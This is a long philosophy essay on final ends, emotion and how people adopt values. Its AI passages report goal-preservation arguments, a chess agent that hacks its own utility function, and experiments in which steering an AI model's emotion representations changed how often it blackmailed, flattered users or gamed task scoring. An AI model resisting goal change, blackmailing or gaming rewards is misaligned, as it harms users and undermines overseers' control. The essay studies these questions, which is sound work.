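Landau (1995), in *The Paradox of the End*, raises a more troubling version of the worry about completion. We often find our activities meaningful while we strive for a goal, then feel empty once we reach it. We therefore seem to have reason both to pursue our goals and to avoid achieving them. The goal begins to look like a means to the striving, which was the real end. But once we see the goal as a pretext for striving, it stops seeming important, and the striving loses its meaning too.

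Landau illustrates this by extending the myth of Sisyphus. The gods condemned Sisyphus to push a rock up a hill for ever, and each time it rolled back down. In Landau's version, the rock one day stays at the top. Sisyphus is jubilant, sleeps for hours and admires the view. Then he grows restless, pushes the rock down the hill himself and walks after it to start again.

The paradox depends on inferring "the goal wasn't valuable in itself" from "striving for the goal gave my life meaning", which doesn't follow. A researcher who cures a disease may feel lost the next morning, but she didn't want the cure as a pretext for keeping busy, and her patients are still well. She feels empty because she has lost the goal that guided how she spent her days. Sisyphus is worse off because, as far as we know, he never cared whether the rock was at the top. Many goals are somewhere between the two, and Landau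 may well be right that people often suspect they invented their goals to keep busy.

Landau describes several ways philosophies and religions have avoided the paradox. Some give people an end that they can approach but never reach, as Plato does with wisdom. Others tell people to act from duty, whatever the result, or to choose activities that are ends in themselves, which is close to Setiya's advice. Landau adds that the paradox could hardly have arisen while most people were busy surviving, because survival is obviously important and nobody finishes securing it.

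Sustained engagement must therefore mean different things for different ends. For a telic end, it means making progress and then stopping. Haase, in *Tenenbaum on instrumental reason and the end of procrastination*, argues that proper reasoning in a telic action, such as building a house, concludes with its completion, so a man who is always working on the house but never puts the roof on isn't reasoning well. For an atelic end, engagement means returning to the activity and paying attention while doing it. Ferrero adds a class of "dialectical" activities, such as the better kinds of friendship, whose point we keep reconsidering as we go. Two friends who met through football and no longer play have to work out what they now do together, and working this out is part of being engaged in the friendship.

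Some ends require almost no activity. A woman may have kept a friend's secret for forty years for the friend's sake. On most days this end only rules out telling the secret, and on many days it doesn't affect what she does, because nobody asks. If sustained engagement meant regular effort, she would hardly count as having the end, even though she has always done what it requires. Sustained engagement should therefore mean only doing what an end requires when the occasion arises.

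### Whether having an end commits us to keeping it

The student did nothing obviously irrational when she put the ukulele under the bed, but Bratman's discussion of a young man described by Jean-Paul Sartre suggests that something can still be lost when a person drops an end. The young man has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. He decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. He thinks the two options are too different to compare, so each decision fits something he values, and he governs himself both times. Bratman thinks that by switching he still governs himself less well *over time*. A person who carries through a plan resembles a group of people acting together, except that the members are the same person at different times, and the young man's earlier and later selves aren't acting together.

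Millgram doubts that people care about having a life that is coherent over time as much as Bratman supposes. Romance readers long for uncontrollable passion, and people have children even though children wreck their plans. Ferrero's summary of work by Chrisoula Andreou raises a related problem. If we think of a person as a series of momentary agents who may not identify with each other, it is unclear why today's agent should defer to what yesterday's agent wanted. Bratman's argument gives the young man a reason to stick to his decision only if he wants his life to be coherent over time.

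Writers on AI have debated whether instrumental rationality itself requires an agent to keep its goals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), someone is instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal that its future self still pursues. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reply that an agent who abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to any goal it has. Before the agent drops the goal, it hasn't yet failed to achieve it, and afterwards the goal is no longer its own. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, but deny that dropping it is instrumentally irrational.

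A critic in an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* adapts one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button today, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She decides not to press it. The critic says she is irrational when she makes this decision, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is refusing a necessary means to it. Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection and answered that keeping the goal is a special kind of means, because an agent who gives it up never fails at a goal she still has. The critic replies that instrumental irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, whether or not the agent later fails.

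I think the critic is right about Marian, but Southan and colleagues are right about a similar case. As Millgram states the basic requirement, a person goes wrong if she refuses the necessary means *and* refuses to give up the goal. If Marian decides that she doesn't want a blue wall after all, and leaves the button alone for that reason, she has given up the goal and done nothing wrong. But if she still wants a blue wall and knowingly lets herself lose interest in it overnight, she violates the requirement, because she has refused the means while refusing to give up the goal.

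The content of the end also matters, in particular whether the agent wants it only for as long as the desire lasts. Southan and colleagues describe Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake when someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. This seems harmless, perhaps only because we assume she wanted cake on the condition that she would still feel like it. Most whims are conditional in this way. The man at the sink wants to hum for as long as he feels like humming, and has no reason to make himself go on feeling like it. A father wants his daughter to be safe even if he stops caring about her. If he knew that a drug would make him indifferent to her, he would have a strong reason not to take it, since she would then have one fewer person looking after her.

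Much depends on how an agent evaluates its future, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips will make 10 today whatever it does. If it keeps its goal, it will make 10 more tomorrow. If it switches to the goal of baking cakes, it will bake 30 cakes tomorrow and make no paperclips.

| How the machine scores its options | Keep the goal | Switch to cakes | What it does |
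| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today only | 10 | 10 | Either |
| Both days, by the goal it has now | 20 | 10 | Keeps the goal |
| Each day, by the goal it has that day | 20 | 40 | Switches |

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the usual argument that an agent intent on maximising a utility function would never choose to alter it. This argument assumes the scoring in the middle row. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows formally that the assumption is necessary. An agent's ability to modify itself is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of doing so and evaluates the future by its current utility function. The paper describes a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to replace its utility function with one that gives the maximum score whatever happens, after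 which it has no interest in chess.

Southan replied in the discussion that the argument doesn't concern any specific utility function or predict what agents will do. An AI might preserve its goals for other reasons, such as caring about them, as people often do. The reply is fair because the middle row shows how an agent of a certain design behaves, not that every rational agent must have that design. But it also limits what the argument can establish about people, because we often judge the future by what we care about now.

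Another participant in the discussion uses "terminal goal" for something an agent cares about the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, which includes not wanting to become someone who doesn't mind murder. Southan prefers to apply the term to any goal that isn't instrumental. Their disagreement is roughly the one between Frankfurt and the simple view. For Frankfurt, an agent who cares about an end is by definition committed to keeping it, while the simple view implies no such commitment.

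Even Frankfurt's kind of commitment needn't be permanent. At forty, the cellist would have refused a pill that took away her love of playing. By seventy, she may have become more interested in her garden, play only when friends visit, and not much mind that her eagerness has faded. If at each stage she looked after what she then cared about, she made no mistake by changing, and playing was still one of her final ends in the years before her eagerness faded.

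## Whether emotion is part of having a final end

By seventy, a cellist may have lost both her eagerness to play and her habit of planning around it. Her eagerness may have been part of what made playing a final end for her, or only a sign that it was one. The difference matters for someone like a trustee who has worked for a library for decades but would feel nothing if it burned down. If feelings are part of having a final end, the library was never a final end for him.

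### Valuing as a disposition to feel

The most direct way to make emotion essential to having a final end is to say that valuing something for its own sake is an emotion. Gaus (1990), in *Value Judgments*, calls it a dispositional emotion, which a person can have without feeling anything at the moment. The cellist has it even when she is asleep, because she is liable to be delighted by a good rehearsal and miserable after a bad one. On this view, a person values something purely as a means when their reason to protect or promote it rests on an emotion toward something else. The cellist has a reason to practise scales because she loves playing, even if she feels nothing for the scales themselves.

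Like hedonism, this account bases value on feeling. But a hedonist thinks pleasure is what is valuable, while Gaus thinks our feelings are generally *about* other things, and he uses those feelings to explain what it is to value those things. If the cellist loves playing, she values the playing and not just the pleasure it gives her. Gaus also rejects the more common view that valuing is mainly a matter of desire.

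On Gaus's account, emotion also separates final ends from means, which Scheffler's emotional condition couldn't do by itself. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ*, argues that emotion can't separate them on Gaus's account either. Suppose your car breaks down just after a repair, through no fault of the mechanic. You value the car only for getting around, and your family has another you could take. You may still scowl at the car and slam the bonnet. Gaus could say that you are really upset about losing your transport, but you still have transport, and your frustration seems to be with the car.

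A defender might reply that Gaus requires a *positive* emotion, and the frustration of someone who slams a car bonnet isn't one. But someone who is frustrated when the car fails is probably also pleased when it starts on a cold morning. The cellist's love of playing shows itself in much the same way, as pleasure when the playing goes well and frustration when it doesn't.

Helm's distinction between the target and the focus of an emotion, in *Emotions and Motivation*, offers a better defence. When a parent is angry with his children for tracking mud into the house, the children are the *target* of his anger. Its *focus* is having a clean house, which matters to him and explains why the mud offends him. Similarly, the car may be the target of your frustration, while the focus is getting around easily or not having wasted money on the repair. Gaus could then say that we value something for its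 own sake only if it is the focus of our emotions.

This deals with the car, but a focus can also be a means. The parent might want a clean house only to impress that evening's guests. He would still be angry about the mud, worried about cleaning it up in time and relieved when he managed it. Even if the real focus of his anger is the guests' good opinion, we would know this only by asking what he wants the clean house *for*, so his emotions wouldn't have shown us which of his ends was final.

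### Emotions that belong together

Helm says that caring about something just *is* having emotions and desires about it that reliably fit together, and would continue to do so in new situations. No single emotion is enough, but each commits us to others with the same focus. A parent who is angry about the mud also ought to be embarrassed if the guests see it, and it would be odd for him to be upset with his children for tidying up their toys. Caring also involves attention and action. Someone who rarely notices when the house gets dirty doesn't care about having a clean one.

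In *Constituting import*, Helm (2009) describes emotions as ways of being pleased or pained by how things are going. They involve a kind of assent that falls short of judgement, which explains how a cellist can be frightened before a concert she firmly believes will go well.

Helm uses this pattern to answer the regress that troubled Frankfurt. An emotion or desire can belong to a person by fitting in with the rest of their emotions and desires, even if they have no higher-order desire to have it. The father's sudden desire to kill his son is not really his own, since it clashes with years of worry, pride and tenderness. The pattern can survive some conflict, as with the parent whose child has rejected him.

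Dogs and cats can care about things in this sense, though Helm thinks they can't care about *what* they care about. People can, and it shows in emotions such as pride and shame. Someone who values courage, for example, is ashamed of acting like a coward. Jaworska (2007), in *Caring and Internality*, observes that young children and people with Alzheimer's disease can also care, and argues that caring therefore doesn't depend on reflecting on our motives or evaluating things. This seems right about the man with dementia who loves singing with his visitors. He may be unable to explain why he sings, but his sadness when they stop is good evidence that he does it for its own sake.

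*Five Theses About Caring* accepts that animals can care and that to care is to value, but denies that caring is an emotion or can be reduced to belief, desire or emotion. It rules out the alternatives one at a time and concludes that caring is its own kind of psychological state. Helm would agree that caring isn't a single emotion. To refute Helm, an argument by elimination would have to rule out that caring is a whole pattern of emotions and desires, as well as that it is any one part of that pattern.

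Helm's example of Martin, a busy executive, shows what acquiring such a pattern would take. To care about his daughter's football, Martin must come to look forward to her matches, hope for an upset, fear a late rally by the other team and get angry at biased referees. Helm thinks Martin can develop these emotions by acting as if he already cared. At first he cheers because he thinks a good father would. If he succeeds, cheering becomes a habit, and he no longer does it for that reason but because she has scored.

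By then Martin feels something he didn't feel before, but his reasons for going have changed too. He used to attend the matches as part of being a good father, and now he wants them to go well for his daughter. These changes needn't happen together. He might stop thinking about what good fathers do and go simply because it is his daughter's match, but still feel very little while he is there. We would naturally say that he goes for her sake but doesn't yet care about football as much as he would like to. The change in his reasons makes the end final, even if he needs both changes to care in Helm's sense.

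### Grief, coffee and a lost ring

Perhaps only special emotions such as grief or adoration distinguish final ends from means. We grieve for people and sometimes for heirlooms, but not for tools. Tenen doubts this because of how we value pleasures. A man may want the pleasure of his morning coffee for its own sake, but he doesn't grieve when the cup is empty, or adore the pleasure, or take pride in it. At most he looks forward to the coffee and is disappointed if he can't have it, and people have the same feelings about things they want only as means.

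Tenen explains the lack of grief with the philosopher Michael Cholbi's view that when someone dies, we grieve for the loss of our relationship with them as it was. If this view extends to other things, we grieve for whatever had a prominent place in our lives. Grief would then be better evidence of how much of a person's life an end affected than of whether the end was final.

Final ends need not be irreplaceable, though Frankfurt says a loved child is irreplaceable to a parent. Someone can enjoy a song on the radio for its own sake and be happy to hear it again a few minutes later instead. Something valued only as a means can also be irreplaceable. Suppose Candace is moving house and loses a ring that her partner's grandmother gave to her partner. Candace has no attachment to the ring and values it only because holding it makes her partner feel connected with the past. No other ring would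 do that, so she has to find this one.

The examples together cover every combination:

| | Would a replacement do? | Does the person value it for its own sake? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The car that breaks down | Yes | No |
| The song on the radio | Yes | Yes |
| The ring, for Candace | No | No |
| The ring, for her partner | No | Yes |

Candace might search for the ring as frantically as her partner, and be just as upset if it never turned up. An observer would have trouble telling which of them valued it for its own sake.

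### Tenen's proposal

Tenen concludes that we should look at why people respond to things as they do, rather than at which responses they have. We may want to protect something, share it or get hold of it whether we value it for its own sake or as a means. When we value a thing for the sake of something else, we tend to think we have reasons for such responses *because we want it to contribute* to that other thing. It can contribute by helping to cause the other thing or by being part of it, so the proposal covers constitutive ends as well as instrumental ones.

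The proposal requires both the desire and the reason. A window shopper may long to wear an expensive coat but not regard this as a reason to buy it. She doesn't value the coat for the sake of wearing it, though she may value looking at it. A student may judge that it would be best to go to the library and study, but want to do anything else. He is going to a party instead, and he still wouldn't want to study if it were cancelled. Tenen thinks that he doesn't value the library for the sake of studying, however good his reasons for going there.

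In a harder case, a vet has to put a woman's dog down. She thinks the vet should use the syringe, but she doesn't seem to *want* anyone to use it. Tenen replies that she does want it used, to end the dog's suffering with as little pain as possible. That is reasonable, though it stretches the word "want" to cover something she dreads.

People can value a thing without thinking about it. Most people never think about the wiring in their fridge, but they would see a reason to repair it if it failed, because they want the fridge to work. To decide what someone values as a means, Tenen holds fixed their plans and the things they value for their own sake. A woman who never plans to marry doesn't value wedding dresses for the sake of wearing one, even if she would want one if she changed her mind.

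Final valuing lacks this ground. A person who values a thing for its own sake tends to see at least some reasons to respond to it that don't depend on wanting it to contribute to something else. This description specifies only what those reasons don't depend on, so different things can provide them. A cyclist may look after a racing bike to win races, or because it is a fine piece of engineering. In the second case she values the bike for its own sake, even though she admires it for how well it does its job.

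One objection is that a man in love always wants the woman he loves to contribute to something, such as an evening they spend together. Tenen answers that he must also have some reasons that depend simply on who she is. If the only reason he can give for wanting to spend the evening with her is his own happiness, he values her for the sake of that happiness.

Under the proposal, the cellist's scales and the audition are means. If she keeps her evenings free for Bach just because it is Bach, she values playing it for its own sake. This would be true even if she wept over the audition and felt calm about Bach.

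It is less clear whether the cellist values the rhythm she taps on the worktop for its own sake. For Tenen, valuing requires treating something as a reason, and infants and animals have at most an early, incomplete form of it. If the cellist treats her pleasure in the rhythm as a reason to tap, she values hearing it for its own sake. If she taps without treating anything as a reason, she doesn't value it in this sense, so Tenen's proposal is stricter here than the simple view.

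Apart from this, Tenen largely returns to the view that a final end is where the reasons stop. Both accounts depend on whether a person wants something only for what it contributes to, but Tenen's makes clear that only "in order to" reasons have to stop, while "because" reasons can continue. For example, the ring matters to Candace's partner because it came from a grandmother. That reason refers to something beyond the ring, but the partner needn't be keeping the ring in order to bring anything about.

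Tenen also allows chains that never end, as when a man works only to eat and eats only to work. Such a man might be irrational, but the proposal describes what valuing is, not when it is rational.

### People whose feelings are flat

The broken car, the coffee and the ring show that emotions don't reliably separate final ends from means. But having a final end might still require a disposition to feel some emotion, even if means often come with the same disposition. None of these cases rules that out, since even the coffee drinker looks forward to his coffee.

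Depression seems to test whether emotion is part of having a final end, because it can flatten a person's feelings about everything she used to love. Gaus and Helm could reply that she still has her emotional dispositions and depression only hides them, much as a glass packed in straw is still fragile. This is plausible if the cellist's delight in playing returns when she recovers, and it fits Arpaly and Schroeder's suggestion that depression can dull pleasure more than desire. But depression often weakens motivation too, as with Laura Brown, so it seldom gives us a case of someone who has lost only her feelings.

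Suppose, though, that the cellist's feelings stay flat for ten years and she still plays every evening. She may be acting from habit, or hoping that music will make her well again. Or she may still think an evening with Bach is better than one without, and arrange her evenings accordingly, in which case she plays for the sake of playing. We can't tell which explanation is true just from the fact that she feels little.

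Salje (2023), in *Depression, Ataraxia and the Pig*, compares the flat feelings of depression with the tranquillity that Epicureans hoped to achieve by restraining their emotions. Both conditions involve muted emotions, but they are very different to live through. Salje suggests that having emotions is valuable partly because it feels good to feel like oneself. The depressed cellist could therefore have lost something important even if playing was still one of her ends.

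The Stoics pose a stronger challenge because they connected emotion with what a person considers important. Nussbaum, in *Emotions as Judgments of Value and Importance*, defends a modified version of their view, on which emotions are judgements that give great importance to people and things outside our control. If this is right, the cellist can't train herself out of every fear and sorrow about playing and still judge it as important as before. But an end can be final without being very important. The coffee drinker wants his coffee for its own sake and presumably knows that it doesn't matter much.

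Imagine that the cellist becomes a Stoic and then injures her hand. She chooses an operation and months of dull exercises so that she can play again, but she will be calm if the treatment fails. A strict Stoic might say that she is only trying to act well, and that playing is an occasion for doing so. Playing then wouldn't be a final end for her, because she would want it for the sake of acting well, but her calm would have nothing to do with this. If she has no further aim, she goes through the treatment for the sake of playing, and her calm is no reason to deny it.

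Helm reports the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's argument that people need emotional responses for practical reasoning. Damasio draws on cases of damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low down at the front of the brain. The classic example is Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway foreman who survived an iron rod passing through his head. Such patients' personalities often change dramatically, though their scores on standard intelligence tests tend to stay the same. Damasio attributes the changes to a loss of emotional responses. In his view, emotional signals mark options as good or bad in the light of past experience, which leaves us fewer to consider.

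If Damasio is right, people with flat feelings may be bad at *achieving* their ends, but they could still have them, since someone can want a thing for its own sake and be bad at deciding how to get it. Intelligence tests don't measure what a person wants, and an injury that changes someone's personality may well change their ends in other ways. A more useful experiment would test whether people whose feelings are flat but whose planning is intact give up time or money for something that brings them no further benefit.

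Helm objects to Damasio's theory on different grounds. A signal can make us more likely to repeat an action without giving us a *reason* to repeat it, and Helm thinks emotions move us by showing us that something matters. That may be how emotions usually work, but the trustee can also see that the library matters by thinking about the people who use it. His lack of feeling is some evidence that he runs it only out of duty or for the prestige. If we learned that neither was his motive, and that he would keep the library open even if nobody knew he was responsible, it would be hard to deny that it was one of his final ends, though we could still doubt that he loved it.

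### Commitment in artificial agents

Helm contrasts people and animals with chess-playing computers, which have goals and choose means to them but don't care whether they win. Helm therefore denies that these computers have genuine desires. On the simple view, checkmate could still be a program's final goal, just as counting sand could.

Language models complicate the contrast because some of their internal states resemble emotions in their effects. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, discusses experiments on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. By altering the model's internal representations of emotion concepts, researchers changed how often it resorted to blackmail, flattered users or exploited flaws in how a task was scored. Zare accepts that these representations influence the model's behavior, but denies that they show either feeling or character.

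For Zare, character also requires that something be at stake for the system itself, that its past shape how it responds now, and that it have a model of itself tied to lasting values. A written low-battery warning doesn't give a machine such a stake, because the machine can ignore the warning but can't run on an empty battery. A stored record of a past favour counts as gratitude only if it changes how the system evaluates things now. Zare suggests comparing an agent that has a real limit on its computing time with one that has only read about such a limit, to see whether the real limit affects planning differently.

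These requirements are closer to Helm's lasting pattern than to any single emotion, and they concern character rather than final ends. A system could meet all of them and still value its computing time only as a means. On the simple view, a system that doesn't meet them could still have a final end for the length of one task.

Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, propose a test of commitment that doesn't depend on emotion. An agent first acquires a commitment in earlier interactions. The experimenters then give it new choices without telling it to honour the commitment, including some where honouring it would interfere with the agent's other objectives. An agent that only follows its current instructions would have no reason to put the commitment ahead of those objectives. Finally, the experimenters remove the commitment and see whether the agent chooses differently.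 The same design can show whether the agent revises the commitment when given a good reason.

Yoshizawa and Kanai also argue that a goal can become an agent's own even if its developers assigned it. This is plausible, since people also get many of their ends from parents and teachers. The test would help show that a commitment lasts and guides behaviour, but not that it is final, since the cellist's wish to win the audition would pass it too. To find out whether a commitment is final, the experimenters would also have to give the agent whatever else the commitment might be a means to, and see whether the agent still kept it.

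## Whether a final end can be adopted for the sake of something else

A retired bus driver takes up birdwatching because his doctor says he needs an interest. Two years later he has forgotten the doctor's advice and gets up at four in the morning to look for a bittern. Birdwatching now seems to be an end in itself for him, but he took it up for his health, and something we take up for its benefits looks like a means. If it had to remain a means, no end adopted for its usefulness could be final, and nobody could act on Frankfurt's claim that it is useful to have final ends.

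Schmidtz starts from the instrumental model of rationality, which is standard in the social sciences. On this model, reasoning can tell people how to get what they want but has to take their final ends as given, so every chain of reasons finishes with something that has no reason behind it. Schmidtz keeps the idea that a choice is rational if it serves an end, and argues that choosing a final end can itself serve an end.

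### Kate's career

As a teenager, Kate has no idea what to do with her life, but she wants to settle on a career. She decides on medicine, goes to medical school and becomes a surgeon. She has various reasons for being a surgeon, but she also comes to pursue it as an end in itself.

Schmidtz calls settling on a career a maieutic end, an end we achieve by coming to have other ends. The word alludes to Socrates, whom people compare to a midwife because he helped students give birth to ideas they already half had. Choosing a college major and finding someone to marry are also maieutic ends. Unlike Reath's deliberator, who asks whether a particular end is worth adopting, Kate has a reason to adopt *some* end before she has one in mind.

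Schmidtz argues that Kate can choose surgery in order to have a career without pursuing it as a means to having one, because choosing an end is different from pursuing it. She chose surgery in order to settle on a career. She can't now be pursuing it for that purpose, because she has already settled on one.

The difference shows when the earlier end goes away. If Kate had become a surgeon only for the prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would lose her reason to be a surgeon. At forty, she no longer has her teenage aim of finding a career, but she has as much reason to operate as ever. Surgery isn't a constitutive end here either, since operating on a patient isn't a way of deciding what to do for a living.

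The bus driver is a slightly different case, because he presumably still wants to be healthy. Schmidtz has a similar example, in which someone would be healthier if they ate broccoli for the taste rather than for their health. They have a reason to acquire the taste only as long as they want to be healthy. Schmidtz thinks this kind of reason can't explain how we choose the ends at which our reasons stop, because it depends on a further end that persists. I think the distinction between choosing and pursuing helps here too. If the bus driver learned that birdwatching did nothing for his health, he would conclude that he had taken it up for a bad reason, but he would still have a reason to go and look for the bittern.

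### Whether the reasons can really change

A critic could insist that we always pursue an end for the reason we chose it. Schmidtz answers that this isn't true by definition, so it would have to be a fact about human psychology, and a surprising one. He gives the example of his own writing, which he does partly because he loves it. When he began doing the things that gave him this love of writing, he may have known that good things happen to people who have it, and it may have helped him get a job at a research university. If the critic were right, Schmidtz could not still want to write after he retires.

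Adopting an end often changes our attitude to it, and we can take this into account when choosing. A student who feels lukewarm about every subject might choose philosophy because she expects to come to see it as good in itself. Few people come to see something that way just by deciding to. Schmidtz says we usually grow into an end by habit, and that nobody comes to love a particular person by an act of will.

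The critic might now say that Kate pursues surgery, and even her marriage, for the sake of a larger end. She no longer has to settle on a career, but she may still want things to live for, and nobody ever finishes finding those. Schmidtz replies by supposing that Kate's husband dies in a car accident. If she had been devoted to him only as a way of having someone to live for, she should now go back to looking for a husband, much as she did when she was single. She can't, because not just anyone could replace him.

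This is persuasive, but Kate's grief isn't quite the right evidence, since a mere means can also be irreplaceable, like the ring that Candace lost. Better evidence would be something Kate did while her husband was alive, such as buying life insurance so that he would be comfortable if she died first. She couldn't have done that to give herself something to live for.

Schmidtz allows that some people go on pursuing their careers only for money or to keep busy, but he needs to show only that a chosen end *can* become final. He also explains why Kate would risk so deep an attachment. Her work and marriage give her so much to live for partly because she has stopped asking what she gets from them.

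### What the search for ends is for

If choosing surgery served the end of finding something to live for, we can ask what that end serves. Schmidtz gives three models, which differ in where the answers stop:

| | Why choose final ends? | Why look for something to live for? | Why survive? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The search is given | To have something to live for | No further reason | The model doesn't ask |
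| Survival is given | To have something to live for | It helps us survive | No further reason |
| Nothing is given | To have something to live for | It helps us survive | To pursue our final ends |

The top row explains how Kate could choose surgery rationally and pursue it for its own sake. But it leaves what Schmidtz calls a loose end, because the search has no justification. The middle row justifies the search on the grounds that people with something to live for have a stronger will to survive, and so a better chance of surviving.

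Most of us want to survive without ever having chosen to, but Schmidtz notes that the strength of that desire varies and depends partly on what we choose. He compares it with a taste for broccoli. If Ulysses expected the Sirens to take away his taste for broccoli, he would simply plan to eat something else, but if he expected them to take away his desire to survive, he would have himself tied to the mast. The desire to survive therefore gives us a reason to protect it, and we protect it by finding things to live for. Once Kate has her patients and her husband, she needs to stay alive for their sakes, so she has a reason to want the survival she first wanted by instinct.

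### Whether the circle justifies anything

The bottom row of the table is circular. We choose final ends to have something to live for, we want something to live for because it helps us survive, and we want to survive in order to pursue our final ends. Schmidtz says that the circle isn't vicious, because its links have "empirical content". Each link is a claim that one thing helps bring about another, and it could be false. The second link, for example, would be false if people with nothing to live for survived just as well as everyone else.

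That can't be the whole answer, because every link also holds for the man who works only to eat and eats only to work, and his life still seems pointless. Unlike his circle, Schmidtz's includes things people pursue for their own sake. Kate wants her patients to recover, and not only because it strengthens her will to live. The circle explains why it was rational for her to acquire this want, but it doesn't have to supply the want itself.

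The stages of the circle also come at different times. At seventeen, Kate wants to survive for no particular reason, and this desire drives her to look for something more. By forty, she has reasons to survive. Schmidtz compares the original desire to a launching pad, which "serves its purpose by being left behind", rather than to a foundation that must keep supporting a building. Other desires, such as a desire to be happy or to avoid boredom, could play the same role. He admits that the argument does not apply to someone who has no such desire.

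Schmidtz thinks that once we have justified every link, there is nothing left to ask about the chain as a whole. This seems right about whether Kate chose rationally, but less convincing about whether surgery is worth devoting a life to. Suppose a lonely young man joins a cult. It gives him something to live for, which strengthens his will to survive, and he needs to survive to serve the cult. Every link is justified, but that doesn't seem to show that the cult is worth devoting a life to. Schmidtz accepts a limit of this kind when he says he has shown that final ends can be rational "as choices, not as ends per se".

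Schmidtz can still criticise the young man in some ways, because some ends give us more to live for than others. A chess grand master may be entirely satisfied with chess only because his devotion has withered his ability to care about anything else. If he tires of it, he will have nothing. The cult may do the same to its members. But if the young man flourishes in the cult and never tires of it, Schmidtz's model gives no reason to think he chose badly. Watson and the rationalists would want to say more.

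The model also leaves a good deal to chance. Kate could have tried to become an astronaut or a jazz guitarist, and she may have found no decisive reason to prefer surgery. Schmidtz says it can then be rational simply to pick something and hope to grow into it, just as it is rational simply to pick a car when we have to buy one and none is clearly the best. This explains why she picked something, but not how she came to see what is good about being a surgeon.

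### Callard on aspiration

In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) asks how a person can bring about such a change in her own values. She adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson, according to which I can't give myself a new value. If the value follows from values I already have, I have only worked out what I was already committed to. If it doesn't, I acquired it by accident or through someone else's influence.

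Much of what we call changing ourselves fits the first half of the dilemma. Someone who wants to be healthy joins a gym, expecting to come to like exercise. Callard calls this self-cultivation, and the bus driver's birdwatching began the same way. Callard accepts that this happens but thinks it can't explain where our most basic values come from. If we trace each value to an earlier one, we eventually reach a child too young to have chosen anything.

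Callard's solution is that some people act on a value they only partly grasp, which she calls aspiration. For example, a student takes a music class because she suspects classical music has something she can't yet hear. She arranges to meet a friend at the symphony so she won't back out and see a film, and pinches herself to stay awake. She can't explain to her own satisfaction what is so good about the music. She thinks of herself as an imperfect version of the music lover she hopes to become, and judges what she does now by that person's standards.

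The student's reason for going to the concert has two sides. Callard calls such reasons proleptic, a term she introduced in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016). One side is something that already appeals to the student, such as a good grade or the chocolate she has promised herself. The other is the value of music, which she will see clearly only later. Callard claims that this later understanding makes the earlier effort reasonable, not that it causes it. The student goes because of her present hopes and beliefs.

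Aspiring also differs from filling in the details of an end. A man who wants an entertaining evening may not know whether he would prefer a party or a film, but he knows why he is finishing his work this afternoon. The music student isn't even sure why she is taking the class, so she has to rely on teachers and friends to tell her whether she is making progress.

Callard therefore gives the moment of choice much less importance than Schmidtz does. *Aspiration*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of the book that contains the chapter, explains that she rejects the assumption that a person simply decides to be changed and the change then takes its course. Thomason's review, also titled *Aspiration*, quotes her as saying that "let's go for it" moments belong to a longer journey. Schmidtz holds that Kate's reason for choosing was complete when she chose, since she already wanted a career,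 whereas Callard holds that an aspirant has a full justification only at the end.

### Whether aspiration needs a special kind of reason

Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, doubts that we need proleptic reasons. He once hated running and wanted to enjoy it. He liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge, but throughout every run he wanted to stop. As he got fitter, running became less unpleasant, and he began to like things about it that he hadn't expected to, such as the sense of control over his own fatigue. Eventually he loved running itself. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, though those reasons changed over time.

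Callard could reply that the runner was cultivating himself, because he began with things he already valued. But the pleasure of mastering his own fatigue wasn't one of them. He discovered it by running, and he didn't need a special kind of reason to discover it.

Katsafanas also thinks Callard exaggerates how unusual it is not to understand one's own goals. People who argue with a friend often don't know how much of the argument is about old resentments, but they are still arguing intentionally. The music student can say that music seems valuable to her and that people she respects love it, which is a good reason to take a class. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* objects instead that Callard's aspirants respect their pursuits without really wanting to engage in them. That is a fair criticism of the student with the chocolate. Most people who come to love music probably enjoyed some of it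 from the start.

I think Katsafanas is right that ordinary reasons can explain each step. They can also explain why someone would try and fail. If the student gives up after two years, still bored, she will never have the understanding that was supposed to justify her efforts, but it was surely reasonable for her to try. Still, Callard is right that the student treats her boredom as a sign that she has more to learn, which a list of her current likes and dislikes would leave out. The bus driver is different, because he could have tried fishing if birds had bored him.

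### When the new end becomes final

When an aspirant's end becomes final depends on which end we mean. Callard's student has at least two: learning to appreciate music and listening to it. According to Katsafanas, she would reject an easy route to a good grade if it didn't also help her to appreciate music. So she already wants to appreciate music apart from the grade, but it doesn't follow that she listens for the sake of listening.

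Callard treats the pinching as a mark of not appreciating music. This is weak evidence, because a devoted listener who has come straight from a night shift might pinch herself to stay awake for the slow movement. The chocolate isn't decisive either, since someone who relies on it may want to hear the music for its own sake, but not enough to sit through all of it without the chocolate.

A more revealing test would be to give the student what she is listening *for*. Suppose she could wake up tomorrow with a full appreciation of music, whether or not she went to tonight's concert. If she would then see no point in going, she has been listening only to learn. If she would be sorry to miss the concert, she already wants to hear it for its own sake, at least a little. Suppose likewise that Kate's family and friends gave her plenty to live for without surgery. In her first term at medical school,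 she might then have seen no reason to carry on, but ten years later she would see one.

Between those dates, her answer may change from week to week. The positions also put the change at different points. On the simple view, listening becomes a final end as soon as the student pursues it even partly for its own sake. For Theunissen, it becomes one only once music has a settled place in her plans and feelings. Frankfurt looks for a commitment to a desire, and the student is, oddly, committed to a desire she hardly has yet. None of these positions makes the answer depend on why she signed up for the class, though how an end began may help us guess whether it is final.

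### Motives that outlive their purpose

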